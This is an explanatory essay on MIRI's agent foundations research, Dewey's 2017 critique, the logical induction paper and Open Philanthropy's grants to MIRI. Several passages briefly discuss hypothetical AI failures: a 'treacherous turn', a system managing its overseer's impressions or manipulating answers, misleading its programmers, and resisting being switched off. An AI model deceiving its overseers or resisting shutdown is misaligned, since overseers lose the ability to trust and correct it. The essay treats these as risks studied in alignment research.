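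Dewey then gave MIRI's work on decision theory as an example that pointed the other way. He was "pretty sure" it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, based mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, and partly on the absence of good objections. Yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which in this case he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication.

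If good work could go unnoticed in philosophy, the same might be true of the rest of HRAD in computer science. Dewey's answer was that he knew philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely and thought highly of it, whereas he had no comparable endorsement of HRAD from AI researchers. That is a consistent position. But the 2016 review had included nothing mainly about decision theory, so the part of HRAD that Dewey rated most highly was missing from the evidence he used against the whole. (Good philosophy may of course be no help to people building AI.)

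On 11 August 2017, a machine learning researcher who had written *Risks from Approximate Value Learning* commented that the AI community's response was not very informative, because most researchers were not aware of MIRI's work. Decision theory was already a well-known topic in philosophy, so philosophers were naturally more receptive. Researchers' unfamiliarity with the work is a good reason to discount the lack of response from the wider field, but it does not apply to the advisers, who knew the work well.

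Richard Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, criticized Dewey more harshly in *What just happened* (2026), accusing him of relying on the taste of people who did not yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. That may be true of some of the academics, but the advisers had been writing about AI safety for some time. The remark Ngo quotes also comes from Dewey's discussion of how to attract more people to the field, where AI researchers' tastes matter whether or not they are right.

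### Training a system to reason as people approve

The reservation that most affected Dewey's final estimate was that he saw a better option, which he called "learning to reason from humans." He based it heavily on Christiano's writing, but he meant a broader family of methods than Christiano's own.

In most machine learning, a system is trained to produce a result, such as a high score in a game, and the way it learns to make decisions is a by-product. Dewey wanted to train the reasoning itself, so that each step matched what people had demonstrated or would approve of. Suppose a delivery company asks such a system to cut its costs. Disabling the sensors that stop tired drivers from working would do that, but the system would have to reach this plan through steps that people endorse, and people would not normally endorse a search for loopholes in the safety rules.

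People also use rules of thumb and sanity checks when they are unsure which theory of reasoning is correct, and a system trained this way could learn those too. Dewey hoped it could also learn to notice when a situation was unfamiliar or when it was unsure that people would approve, and to check with them before acting.

#### Christiano's crater

Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that a system need not copy human judgement perfectly for this approach to work. Even a system with a very vague understanding of people can infer that its user would not approve of being killed. Christiano pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with the right one in a "massive crater" of others that are good enough. A system anywhere in the crater may be wrong about many things its user wants, but it can still infer that it should ask and that it should not manipulate the answer.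 The answers then move it towards the right interpretation, so its designers only have to start it somewhere in the crater.

Christiano made a closely related argument in an essay on corrigibility, which *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences. If it has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, it will pass on the distortion, which may get worse with each generation. But a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even if its own understanding of them is still inaccurate, so its mistakes can shrink over time.

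Christiano thought a bad outcome was more likely to come from a mistake in the underlying framework than from a poor model of what people want. For example, if training rewards answers that merely look good to the overseer, the system may learn to manage the overseer's impressions. Asking questions would not correct such a system, because it would have a reason to influence the answers.

#### How much theory the alternative needs

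Dewey thought this approach would cope better with surprises than HRAD, which relies on researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before anyone builds the system. He also thought that if a lack of theory turned out to be dangerous, some informative failures would probably show up in earlier and weaker systems, and researchers who cared about alignment could then go back to the theory. He did not consider this guaranteed, and he was fairly sure that some failures would not appear early, such as what Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", which happens only once a system is very capable.

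Dewey was about 75% confident that other research was more promising. He did not go higher because his arguments were loose, little work existed on the subject, and learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to align in a system far more capable than a person. He also thought parts of HRAD might prove necessary, such as logical uncertainty or the "benign universal prior", a version of Solomonoff's method that stays trustworthy even if some of its hypotheses contain intelligent agents who are simulating the AI system.

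In the comments, Wei Dai, an independent thinker whose ideas had influenced MIRI's decision theory, suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. He also doubted that a system limited to reasoning that its overseers approved of could compete with one whose owners let it use any technique that worked.

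Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise than MIRI's because it was more concrete, and that he was already writing code for it. He expected MIRI's approach to run into many of the same problems. Solomonoff induction and logical induction, for example, can fail in ways similar to machine learning. He thought that if the two approaches shared these difficulties, researchers should work on them before decision theory or logical uncertainty.

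Dewey agreed that Wei Dai's point about scrutiny had some merit. But he thought Christiano had given a more solid case for his own approach than MIRI had for HRAD, although Christiano was the only person making it. After all those conversations, Dewey still had trouble understanding any argument for HRAD more detailed than the four steps.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the same thread that MIRI thought the alternative would not work, not that it was too easy or too modest. He quoted a summary by Christiano, the person who had thought most about the approach. Christiano put the chance that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50" and gave MIRI's position as "obviously not". Dewey's 75% does not conflict with Christiano's estimate because it covers a wider range of methods.

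### From 25% to 10%

Dewey's estimates fit together as follows.

| Claim | Dewey's credence |
|---|---|
| HRAD will apply to early advanced AI systems | About 25% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help to build aligned AI, if people did little other alignment research | About 20% |
| Other research is more promising than HRAD | About 75% |
| Mature HRAD would significantly help, given the other research | About 10% |

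Dewey reached the 20% by combining his doubts about applicability with the shortage of advocates. The shortage seems to account for only the small step down from 25%, but it may have influenced him more than that, because he also treated the researchers' lack of interest as evidence that HRAD would not apply, and may already have counted it in the 25%.

He did not show how he got from 20% to 10%, but one can work out what the figures imply. Suppose the 75% is the chance that the alternative works, and that this is independent of whether HRAD would help. If the alternative fails, HRAD keeps all its value. If it works, HRAD keeps some fraction *r*. Then

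0.20 × (0.25 + 0.75*r*) = 0.10

which gives *r* = 1/3. On this reading, HRAD keeps a third of its value even in a world where people can train AI systems to reason as humans approve. Half of the final 10% comes from such worlds and half from worlds where the alternative fails. That is more generous than Dewey's text, which says that a successful alternative would not seem to leave much room for HRAD to help. If it left no room at all, the answer would be 5%.

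However, the two chances may not be independent. If advanced AI is very different from the systems of 2017, HRAD is more likely to apply and a method based on machine learning is perhaps more likely to fail. If the alternative fails in half of the worlds where HRAD would help, the result is 10% even with *r* = 0. Dewey gave round numbers and put question marks after some of them, so they are too imprecise to tell which of these he had in mind.

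All the figures for how much HRAD would help also assume that it reaches "a high level of maturity", and Dewey did not estimate how likely MIRI was to get that far. The chance that funding HRAD would lead to safer AI was therefore lower than 10%.

### Why he still wanted someone to do it

A 10% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe is worth a lot, so Dewey did not conclude that funders should drop HRAD. Instead, he compared it with other AI safety research on practical grounds. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants in this area to come from increasing the number of people who understood both AI research and its risks, and HRAD was worse at this because it had so little support among AI researchers. But other researchers and funders were much more likely to neglect HRAD, so a grant could make a bigger difference. MIRI could also expand with more money alone, whereas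 other safety projects had taken up a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

Dewey was therefore much keener on other safety research, but he was still "excited to support at least some HRAD work". He wanted enough of it to keep producing evidence about whether the theory would apply, and to give other AI researchers a chance to come across it and become advocates. People would then be reasonably likely to find out if HRAD was more important than it looked. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about recommending money to expand its HRAD capacity.

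This is a sensible way to treat a long shot, but the post gives little support for the claim about size. A commenter called Eli suspected that Dewey would have found MIRI's size about right even if it had been half or twice as big. Eli also wrote that if a topic had a 10% chance of being decisive, as many people as possible should work on it. That goes too far, because Dewey's 10% depended on the theory reaching maturity, and those people could work on something more promising. Ngo objected that MIRI became a small, niche part of an explosively growing field. Dewey had judged only how many people were needed to keep the option open, not what share of the field they should be.

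In the LessWrong discussion *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a commenter raised another argument for continued support by quoting a blog post by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. She recommended treating safety research as a portfolio. Nobody knows which assumptions about advanced AI are correct, and MIRI's research relied on a combination that no other group was exploring, so it could be useful even to people who thought those assumptions were probably wrong.

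### Soares's reply

Soares replied in the comments and called the post a solid summary of Dewey's views. He thought the steps about mistakes were a decent account of why MIRI prioritized HRAD, but he reworded the third. Dewey had written that even minor mistakes were likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. Soares preferred to say that many seemingly small mistakes early in the design can make the resulting system extremely difficult to align.

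He compared these mistakes to a decision from the early 1970s about the programming language C. C doesn't store the length of a piece of text. It marks the end with a zero, and a program copying the text continues until it reaches that zero. If a programmer has set aside 8 bytes for a name and someone types 20 characters, a careless program writes the last 12, and the zero, over whatever is stored next in memory. An attacker can sometimes choose those characters to take control of the program. Storing the length in front of the text would have made this mistake easier to avoid, and decades later the decision not to do so was still a major source of security holes.

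The example shows how a small early choice can become very hard to undo once a lot of software depends on it. It supports HRAD less well. The designers of C needed to foresee how people would use the language. They did not need a deeper theory to know about the alternative, because both ways of storing text were simple and well understood.

Soares also said that he did not expect the software for an advanced AI system to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a system with a serious design flaw would most likely not work. It might also be so obviously misaligned that its developers would see that they should not use it. If a careful team failed, he thought it would probably be because the team never managed to build such a system, or because it could tell that its system was misaligned but could not fix it in a reasonable amount of time.

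Dewey found this particularly helpful. The main danger in his version of the argument is a hidden mistake, whereas in Soares's version the team often knows about the problem but can't solve it. That brings Soares closer to Dewey's expectation that early failures would be informative. But it also suggests an objection to Dewey's plan to return to the theory when a need for it appears, because by then there may not be time to develop it.

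#### Failures that MIRI could foresee

Soares also wanted less emphasis on unknown unknowns. He wrote that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure it thought were easy to foresee. In the next paragraph, though, he wrote that MIRI's work on logical uncertainty was not motivated by a particular failure. MIRI worked on the problem because any AI system in the real world would have to reason under that kind of uncertainty, and people would need to understand how the system did so to make sure it was working towards the right goal.

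Dewey was confused because the logical uncertainty example looked to him like a case where MIRI was explicitly not using failures to choose its problems. He asked for one or two foreseeable kinds of failure that some HRAD topic would address. He had asked MIRI a similar question during the 2016 review, and Soares had later regretted trying to answer it.

This time Soares listed three kinds of failure. A system may be drawn to extreme solutions at the edge of what its instructions allow. It may pursue a goal that matches the intended one while it is weak but diverges from it as it grows more capable. Or it may have a reason to mislead its programmers, if it expects to do better when they believe something false. He said that all of MIRI's research decisions depended on a background view in which failures like these were likely, but he did not think each open problem matched a particular failure.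 He thought, for example, that a better understanding of how to reason about actions one does not take would help people understand the first advanced AI systems in general, which would make it easier to deal with deception and several other problems at once.

This explained how MIRI chose its problems but did not provide what Dewey had asked for. Soares named failures and a topic, and connected them by saying that studying the topic would improve people's general understanding of advanced AI systems, but Dewey's main doubt was whether HRAD would do that.

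#### The examples of Bayes and Shannon

Soares answered Dewey's complaint about the lack of precedents more directly. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and searching through a tree of possible actions. He considered Shannon's work on chess, Turing's on computation and the Bayesian theory of probability better examples of useful theory. Machine learning researchers often justify a method by showing how it relates to ideal Bayesian reasoning, and Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

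He referred Dewey to the 2015 post on MIRI's approach for more detail. The post notes that Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what machines could compute before modern computers existed. For hundreds of years, people who tried to define uncertainty precisely kept running into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave probability theory firm foundations. The post also mentions that DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on the theory behind AIXI, among four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI.

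Probability theory is a good answer to Dewey. Its few axioms describe one aspect of reasoning, and engineers use it to design learning systems and to find out what those systems cannot learn. Legg's thesis is weaker evidence, because it seems to have encouraged DeepMind's founders more than it guided their designs. MIRI also listed only successes. It wrote that many people who tried to lay the foundations of a new field had succeeded, but it did not count those who had failed, so the examples cannot show how likely MIRI was to succeed.

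### What the discussion left unanswered

Dewey's only reply to the point about Bayes and Shannon was that he was "planting a flag" and thinking about it so he could respond well. He did not return to it later in the thread. Soares had said he was unsure whether he and Dewey meant different things by basic insights or disagreed about how useful such theory is in practice, and they did not settle that question.

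Soares's replies didn't address the shortage of advocates. They also didn't argue against learning to reason from humans, although Dewey had called this the most significant factor in his comparison with other research. Bensinger said MIRI thought such methods would fail, but that explaining why took a long discussion. Soares said MIRI and Open Philanthropy were still discussing many of these points privately and hoped to make some of the discussion public.

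Dewey had warned that he probably could not answer everyone, and he did not respond to two substantial objections from Wei Dai. Wei Dai asked whether Dewey had taken into account the notes Christiano added to an old post during 2016, which described some parts of Christiano's approach as harder than he had thought. He also pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. One adviser, replying in a personal capacity, said that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving away from it. Wei Dai named several other people who knew the work well, including Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski.

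The August commenter also objected that HRAD was more about defining problems than solving them, so it did not really compete with learning to reason from humans. The commenter argued that the standard description of an AI system as a reward maximiser leaves out important problems, which someone has to identify whichever method developers use. Nobody took up this objection.

Dewey was not sure how far he and MIRI disagreed about whether HRAD would apply to early advanced AI. He thought they might really differ over the alternatives to HRAD, or over strategy. Three years later, Issa Rice reviewed the public debates for *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020) and still found it unclear what the disagreement was about. Rice set out several arguments for the work. In one, HRAD only has to make people less confused, so that they can predict and fix safety problems, even without exact equations.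 In another, it has to produce a mathematical theory precise enough to build an agent from. Dewey's doubts about complete axiomatic descriptions apply mainly to the second argument, and Soares's replies mostly defended the first.

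## Why the funder gave more after its critical review

Open Philanthropy limited its 2016 grant to $500,000 because of its reservations about MIRI's research. In October 2017 it awarded another $3.75 million over three years, although it still had most of those reservations. The main reason for the new grant was a very positive review of logical induction, the one item in the 2016 sample that no outside expert had assessed. When MIRI announced the 2016 grant, it said this result was more significant than the two papers on logical uncertainty that led to it.

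### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor published the method in September 2016 in *Logical Induction*. They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The prices are the beliefs of an idealised reasoner, who must buy and sell at them but can revise them every day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly works through the proofs of a formal system and adds to a list of settled statements. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

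A trader is a program that places orders each day after seeing the prices so far. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It *exploits* the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The five researchers make this exact by valuing the trader's holdings in every "world", or every way of labelling statements true or false that fits the list so far. An unsettled share is worth $1 in some worlds and nothing in others. The trader exploits the market if these valuations, taken over all days and all worlds, never fall below some fixed figure but have no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

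Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover takes ten days to prove it. A trader who buys one share a day has risked at most $5 by then, and every share bought after that earns a guaranteed 50 cents. A logical inductor therefore can't leave the price at 50 cents.

This rule relaxes the standard used in an old argument for ordinary probability theory, which holds that your beliefs are irrational if a bookmaker could sell you a set of bets that is sure to lose. By that standard, anyone who has not worked out every consequence of their beliefs is irrational, because the bookmaker needs to know only one theorem that they don't. Logical induction counts only bets that an efficient program could find.

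### Two traders and the digits of pi

Suppose that on day *n* the market prices ten statements, one for each possible value of the digit of pi at position 10ⁿ. The prover will settle them, but much later. Suppose also that no efficient program can predict these digits, or pick out a group of them in which some value is more common than usual.

One trader watches how often each value comes up. If the market keeps selling "the digit is 7" at 4 cents, the trader buys a share, waits for the prover to settle it, and then buys another. A hundred shares cost $4 and pay about $10. If the price is 15 cents, the trader sells instead and gains about 5 cents a share. The market can avoid unlimited losses only if its price approaches 10 cents.

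A second trader doesn't use frequencies and only adds up the ten prices. If they total 90 cents, it buys one share of each. Exactly one share will pay $1, so the trader makes 10 cents whatever the digit is. If they total $1.20, it sells one share of each and makes 20 cents.

These traders enforce the separate aims of MIRI's two earlier papers. *Inductive Coherence* had only the second trader's rule, so it did not obviously rule out a reasoner who put nearly all the probability on 7. In the market, that reasoner might charge 91 cents for 7 and 1 cent for each other value. These prices add up to $1, so the second trader has no profitable trade to make. But the first trader can sell shares in 7 at 91 cents, pay out $1 about one time in ten, and make an average profit of 81 cents per share.

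Soares had been surprised that the simple brute-force methods for the two aims did not combine. The market combines them by requiring less of each expert. In EvOp, the algorithm from *Asymptotic Convergence*, every expert was a forecaster, whereas a trader in the market only has to spot one kind of mistake in the combined forecast. For example, a trader can profit when a statement and its double negation have different prices, even if it doesn't know what the statement means.

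The new method also handles a version of the coin example that MIRI had used against standard forecasting methods. In this version, one distant digit of pi decides whether the first statement is true, another decides the next 10, and another the next 100. A logical inductor learns to give each statement a probability of about 50%, provided the digits are hard to predict. Unlike EvOp, it does not need a pool that already contains an optimal forecaster, and its guarantees cover fixed mathematical facts.

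Prices can also become accurate long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a quick method writes out one theorem after another, and the prover needs 10ⁿ days to prove theorem *n*. The price of theorem *n* on day *n* still approaches $1 as *n* grows, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying cheap shares in theorems. The researchers compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

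### How the algorithm finds its prices

The five researchers also proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Each day the program combines a growing collection of traders into one large trader and limits how much each member can lose. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can make almost no profit. Any trader that could exploit the market would eventually join the collection and give the large trader unlimited profits. The prices prevent this, so no such trader exists.

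Suitable prices exist only because a trader's orders must change gradually as prices change. For example, traders might bet on the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". A trader who bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would profit whatever the market did. If the trader's orders have to shift gradually from buying to selling, there is a price at which the trader does neither.

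The same condition lets a logical inductor hold accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities. The inductor also learns to trust the formal system behind it and, in most cases, its own future beliefs. This does not contradict Gödel, because assigning a claim a high probability does not prove it. Soares cited the result as recent progress toward showing mathematically that reasoning with probabilities avoids Gödel's obstacle.

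The researchers listed seventeen desirable properties for such a reasoner and designed the method to meet only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit. They proved that versions of ten more follow from the single rule about traders. This at least partly answers the external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* who could not see why its conditions were the right ones.

### What logical induction does not provide

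The researchers say logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and call their running time abysmal. They compare the method with Solomonoff's ideal forecaster. They think that theory was still useful because its idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. They hoped logical induction would supply a similar idea for reasoning about logic.

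The guarantees are asymptotic. As with inductive coherence, no program can compute in general how long they take to apply, because such a program could be used to decide which statements are provable.

The rule doesn't constrain any particular day either. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and the reasoner would still be a logical inductor. The reviewers' objection to guarantees about the limit therefore applies to logical induction too.

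A user also cannot tell the algorithm to concentrate on one question. Nor is the algorithm guaranteed to reason well about what would follow from a false statement, the kind of reasoning Soares wanted for decision theory. The researchers thought a logical inductor might reason sensibly about a false statement it had not yet refuted, but they had not proved this.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, added that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". This is awkward for a research programme that wanted people to understand how AI systems reason. The theory specifies clearly which beliefs to aim for but explains much less about how the algorithm arrives at them.

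Logical induction soon attracted some attention outside MIRI. In October 2016 MIRI pointed to discussions on two mathematics blogs, *n-Category Café* and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Shtetl-Optimized*. Before the reviews, Soares had guessed that Aaronson or someone of similar calibre would be at least a little excited by the two earlier papers if he saw them together, but would call them very preliminary.

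### The review that changed the funder's mind

Open Philanthropy had held back in 2016 because it doubted the research and worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By October 2017 it had made several more grants in the field, so it was less worried about how a large grant would look. The new review also made it easier to judge the technical quality of MIRI's work.

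The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered this person outstanding, as did the machine learning community in general. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who fitted this description so well and was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It did not name the reviewer, and its account of the grant includes none of the review's arguments.

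After considering the advisers' opinions and arguments, the funder was still sceptical of the research on balance. But it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different the work was from other AI safety research. These positions are compatible. If a review raised the chance of a breakthrough from a hypothetical 2% to 6%, a breakthrough would still be unlikely, but its expected benefit would triple.

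Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally make such a large grant to a laboratory based on one review. It was also relying on its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI.

The new grant was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 rate but less than the $1.5 million a year that the funder had turned down. Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the funder usually prefers not to go above half, so that other donors share the cost and the organisation stays independent.

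The money was for general support, so MIRI did not have to spend it on logical induction. It planned to spend most of it on salaries, including those of research engineers. The research directions it had begun that year, 2017, became its largest focus. A review of one published theorem therefore probably helped fund a good deal of unpublished research that the reviewer had not assessed.

### The grants after 2017

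Open Philanthropy set the size of its next two grants to MIRI by combining the judgements of members of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support on how much MIRI should get. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, Open Philanthropy said its view of the pros and cons was similar to what it had already published. It said the same in 2020.

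| Award date | Amount awarded | Period | Average per year | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | The 2016 review and MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | Positive review of logical induction; aim of funding half the budget |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 | Committee's combined judgements |
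| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 | Committee's combined judgements |

These awards total about $14.6 million. The table leaves out $150,000 for stipends and guidance to help programmers and other technical people move into AI safety. It also leaves out money that went through MIRI to AI Impacts, a project that studies strategic questions about advanced AI, because none of that money was for MIRI's own research.

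The 2019 figure includes an amount Open Philanthropy added that November. MIRI later described a payment of about $1.06 million as the second half of the 2019 grant, which suggests the original award was about $2.1 million and the addition about $0.5 million.

Public records also give two totals for 2020. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750, the part that came from Open Philanthropy's main funders. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to support some of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership, but other funders supplied the money, so MIRI still got the full amount.

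The sums awarded do not show how much MIRI had to spend in any one year, because the grants overlapped. When it announced the 2020 grant, MIRI (2020) added the $1.06 million still due from 2019 and divided the total by two:

($7.70 million + $1.06 million) / 2 = $4.38 million a year

That was about 60% of the budget MIRI predicted for 2020 and 2021, so the funder exceeded its usual limit of half. In its year-end update, MIRI (2020) counted $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy among the support it received in 2020. This figure equals the two-year average, so it may not be the exact amount MIRI received that year. MIRI received about $2 million from everyone else and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million.

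The 2020 grant appears to be the last general support that MIRI received from Open Philanthropy. MIRI calculated that the money covered the period up to the end of 2021. Neither organisation seems to have explained publicly why no further grant followed, or whether MIRI asked for one. In its late 2020 update, MIRI reported that it had lost confidence in its main research, was looking for a new strategy, and was skipping its usual winter fundraiser to wait until its plans were firmer. So MIRI plausibly did not apply, but it is equally possible that Open Philanthropy was no longer willing to fund it.

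### Whether MIRI met the conditions of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI after two years. It had expected to need new reasons for support by then, such as a case for the research that was easier to check or impressive results from the machine learning agenda.

The 2017 grant came about fourteen months after the first, so these conditions did not yet apply. But Open Philanthropy committed to three years of funding, which extended well past the date set for the reassessment. It said it was renewing and increasing its support sooner than expected.

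The review of logical induction would have met those conditions only on a generous reading. Logical induction was part of the Agent Foundations agenda, not the machine learning agenda. The review made a stronger case that the research might be valuable, but others could hardly check it, since neither the reviewer's name nor the arguments are public.

By February 2019 the two years had passed. Open Philanthropy's short explanations of the 2019 and 2020 grants do not mention the conditions or describe a new technical assessment. The committee may have considered such questions privately, but the funder increased its support without publicly showing that MIRI had met the funder's 2016 standard. This did not break a promise, because the funder had only said what it would "probably" need.

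### How much one enthusiastic review should count

The favourable review and the unfavourable ones were mostly about different work. The external reviewers in 2016 judged the two earlier papers on logical uncertainty separately, whereas the 2017 reviewer assessed the result of combining them. The reviewers could therefore all be right, with two modest papers leading to a much better one. This supports Soares's claim that the conflict between the papers' methods was the interesting part.

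It also matters how many people Open Philanthropy asked, which it did not disclose. Suppose an important result would excite half of all outstanding researchers, and a mediocre one would excite a tenth. If the funder asks one researcher, excitement is five times as likely if the result is important. If it asks five, exactly one being excited is about twice as likely if the result is mediocre, because an important result would usually excite more of them. The funder said it had previously found nobody comparable, which suggests that it had been looking for some time, though perhaps not by showing people this paper.

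An expert in machine learning is qualified to judge whether logical induction is good mathematics, and perhaps whether it could inspire better learning systems. But the advisers mainly doubted whether work of this kind would make advanced AI safer. Enthusiasm from a reviewer who cares about safety is some evidence that it would, but nobody outside Open Philanthropy can tell how strong that evidence is without knowing the reviewer's reasons.

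Dewey's estimates from July 2017 give a rough idea of how far such a review should have moved a sceptic. One of his doubts was that the research lacked strong advocates among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy had found one by October, but this doubt seems to account for only the drop from 25% to 20% in his figures. His other doubts did not depend on how good the mathematics was.

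## What MIRI gave up between 2017 and 2024

MIRI continued the Agent Foundations agenda for nearly eight years after Open Philanthropy's review, and cut back two other research programmes before ending it. The three programmes overlapped, and MIRI explained the end of each separately.

| Research | How it ended | Reason MIRI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning agenda, announced in 2016 | MIRI cut it back in 2017 | Progress looked harder than in its other research |
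| 2017-initiated directions | MIRI stopped focusing its main efforts on them in 2020 | Too little hope of success, and progress was too slow |
| Agent Foundations agenda, MIRI's main focus from 2013 | MIRI parted with the team in 2024 | Significant results looked unlikely in the time available |

### The machine learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second research agenda, in case methods like the machine learning of the time led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Half of its research team, including Critch and Patrick LaVictoire, would spend most of their time on this agenda for at least a year. They planned to study systems that carry out limited tasks, and started with eight problems.

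One problem was how a system could detect that its training data is ambiguous. Suppose every training picture of a tank shows a cloudy day and every other picture shows a sunny one. The data doesn't show whether a classifier should detect tanks or clouds, so the classifier should flag a picture of a tank in sunshine for a person to check. Another problem was side effects. A system building a house for a homeless family should not pull down the neighbours' houses for materials. Designers can forbid that shortcut, but they can't list every bad one in advance, so MIRI wanted a general way to limit a system's impact. A third problem was how to design a system that has no reason to stop people from switching it off.

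This was much closer to the work Open Philanthropy's advisers favoured. In the announcement, MIRI thanked Christiano for helping seed many of the ideas and the other three advisers for valuable discussion.

That July, MIRI expected to divide its time about equally between its two agendas. In its August strategy update, MIRI (2016) predicted that Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and two others would make modest progress on the new agenda, but thought it was too new to say whether a breakthrough was likely.

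The results fell short of this. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) scores the previous year's progress from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI counted most of the machine learning agenda under "error tolerance" and "value specification". It had predicted a 3 for each, but gave them a 1 and a 2 respectively. Logical uncertainty, which it scored together with induction by an agent inside the world, got a 5. MIRI assigned these scores itself, and its researchers had spent less than eight months on the machine learning agenda, so the low scores were at most an early sign of trouble.

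By July 2017 Taylor and LaVictoire had left and four new full-time researchers had joined, including Demski and Benson-Tilsen. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) links a shift in research priorities to these staff changes. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) explains the shift differently, saying that the machine learning agenda had proved "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other research. MIRI still considered the agenda's problems highly important and said it returned to them regularly. Both explanations may be true, but it is unclear whether the researchers left because the agenda was going badly or MIRI cut it back because they had left.

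Some of the topics continued under another name. In 2017 Garrabrant reorganised Agent Foundations into four areas, which he and Demski later presented as parts of one problem called *embedded agency*. Two of them, decision theory and an agent's model of a world that contains it, were already in the original agenda. The third, "robust delegation", was about when one agent can trust another, such as a successor or an AI system acting for a person, and it covered most of the machine learning agenda. The fourth, "subsystem alignment", was new and dealt with the risk that parts of an AI system might pursue goals of their own.

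### New foundations for optimisation

In early 2017 MIRI's senior staff decided that AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought. One reason was that AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any major new idea. MIRI's researchers disagreed about dates, and collectively they still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035. But MIRI concluded that it should favour research that could produce results sooner, and that AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems. It planned to explore some "very preliminary" new directions that year.

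It also had much more money. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, nearly three times what it spent that year and more than two and a half times what it raised in 2016. About 42% came from cryptocurrency donations, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and about $765,000 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In its December fundraiser, MIRI (2017) said it hoped to hire around ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It expected this growth to bring its budget to $3.5 million in 2019, but it spent at least $5.4 million that year.

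MIRI explained the purpose of the new work by reasoning backwards from a good outcome. To reach one, developers would need to know which problem each part of an AGI system was solving and how the parts interacted. MIRI doubted that developers could add this understanding to most systems later without years of delay. So they would have to start with a kind of AI that was easy to understand, and MIRI wanted to help make that possible.

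MIRI's *2018 Update*, published that November under Soares's name, gives the fullest public description of the projects. The most ambitious aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to *gradient descent*, the standard way to train a neural network. In gradient descent, a computer measures the network's error, slightly adjusts millions of numbers in the network to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The trained network may work very well, but nobody has decided what its numbers mean.

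MIRI worried that a neural network trained by gradient descent might end up with a different goal from the one its designers intended, much as people use birth control even though evolution selected their ancestors for passing on their genes. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable as gradient descent but produced systems people could understand and align. It did not expect this method to match machine learning in speed or efficiency, and said its algorithms would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

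Another aim was to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the handwritten rules of early AI. MIRI also ran experiments on alignment problems it considered deeper than any previously tested in software. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language that makes it easy to specify precisely what kinds of input and output each part of a program has.

The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI saw them as a new way to attack the same problems. Soares wrote that people who weren't excited by logical induction or MIRI's decision theory probably wouldn't like the new work either. While working on it, he also solved the original version of one of the agenda's problems, the problem of when an agent can trust successors like itself.

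Both programmes aimed at what MIRI called *deconfusion*, which means learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians in 1700. Later mathematicians worked out clear concepts that students can now learn.

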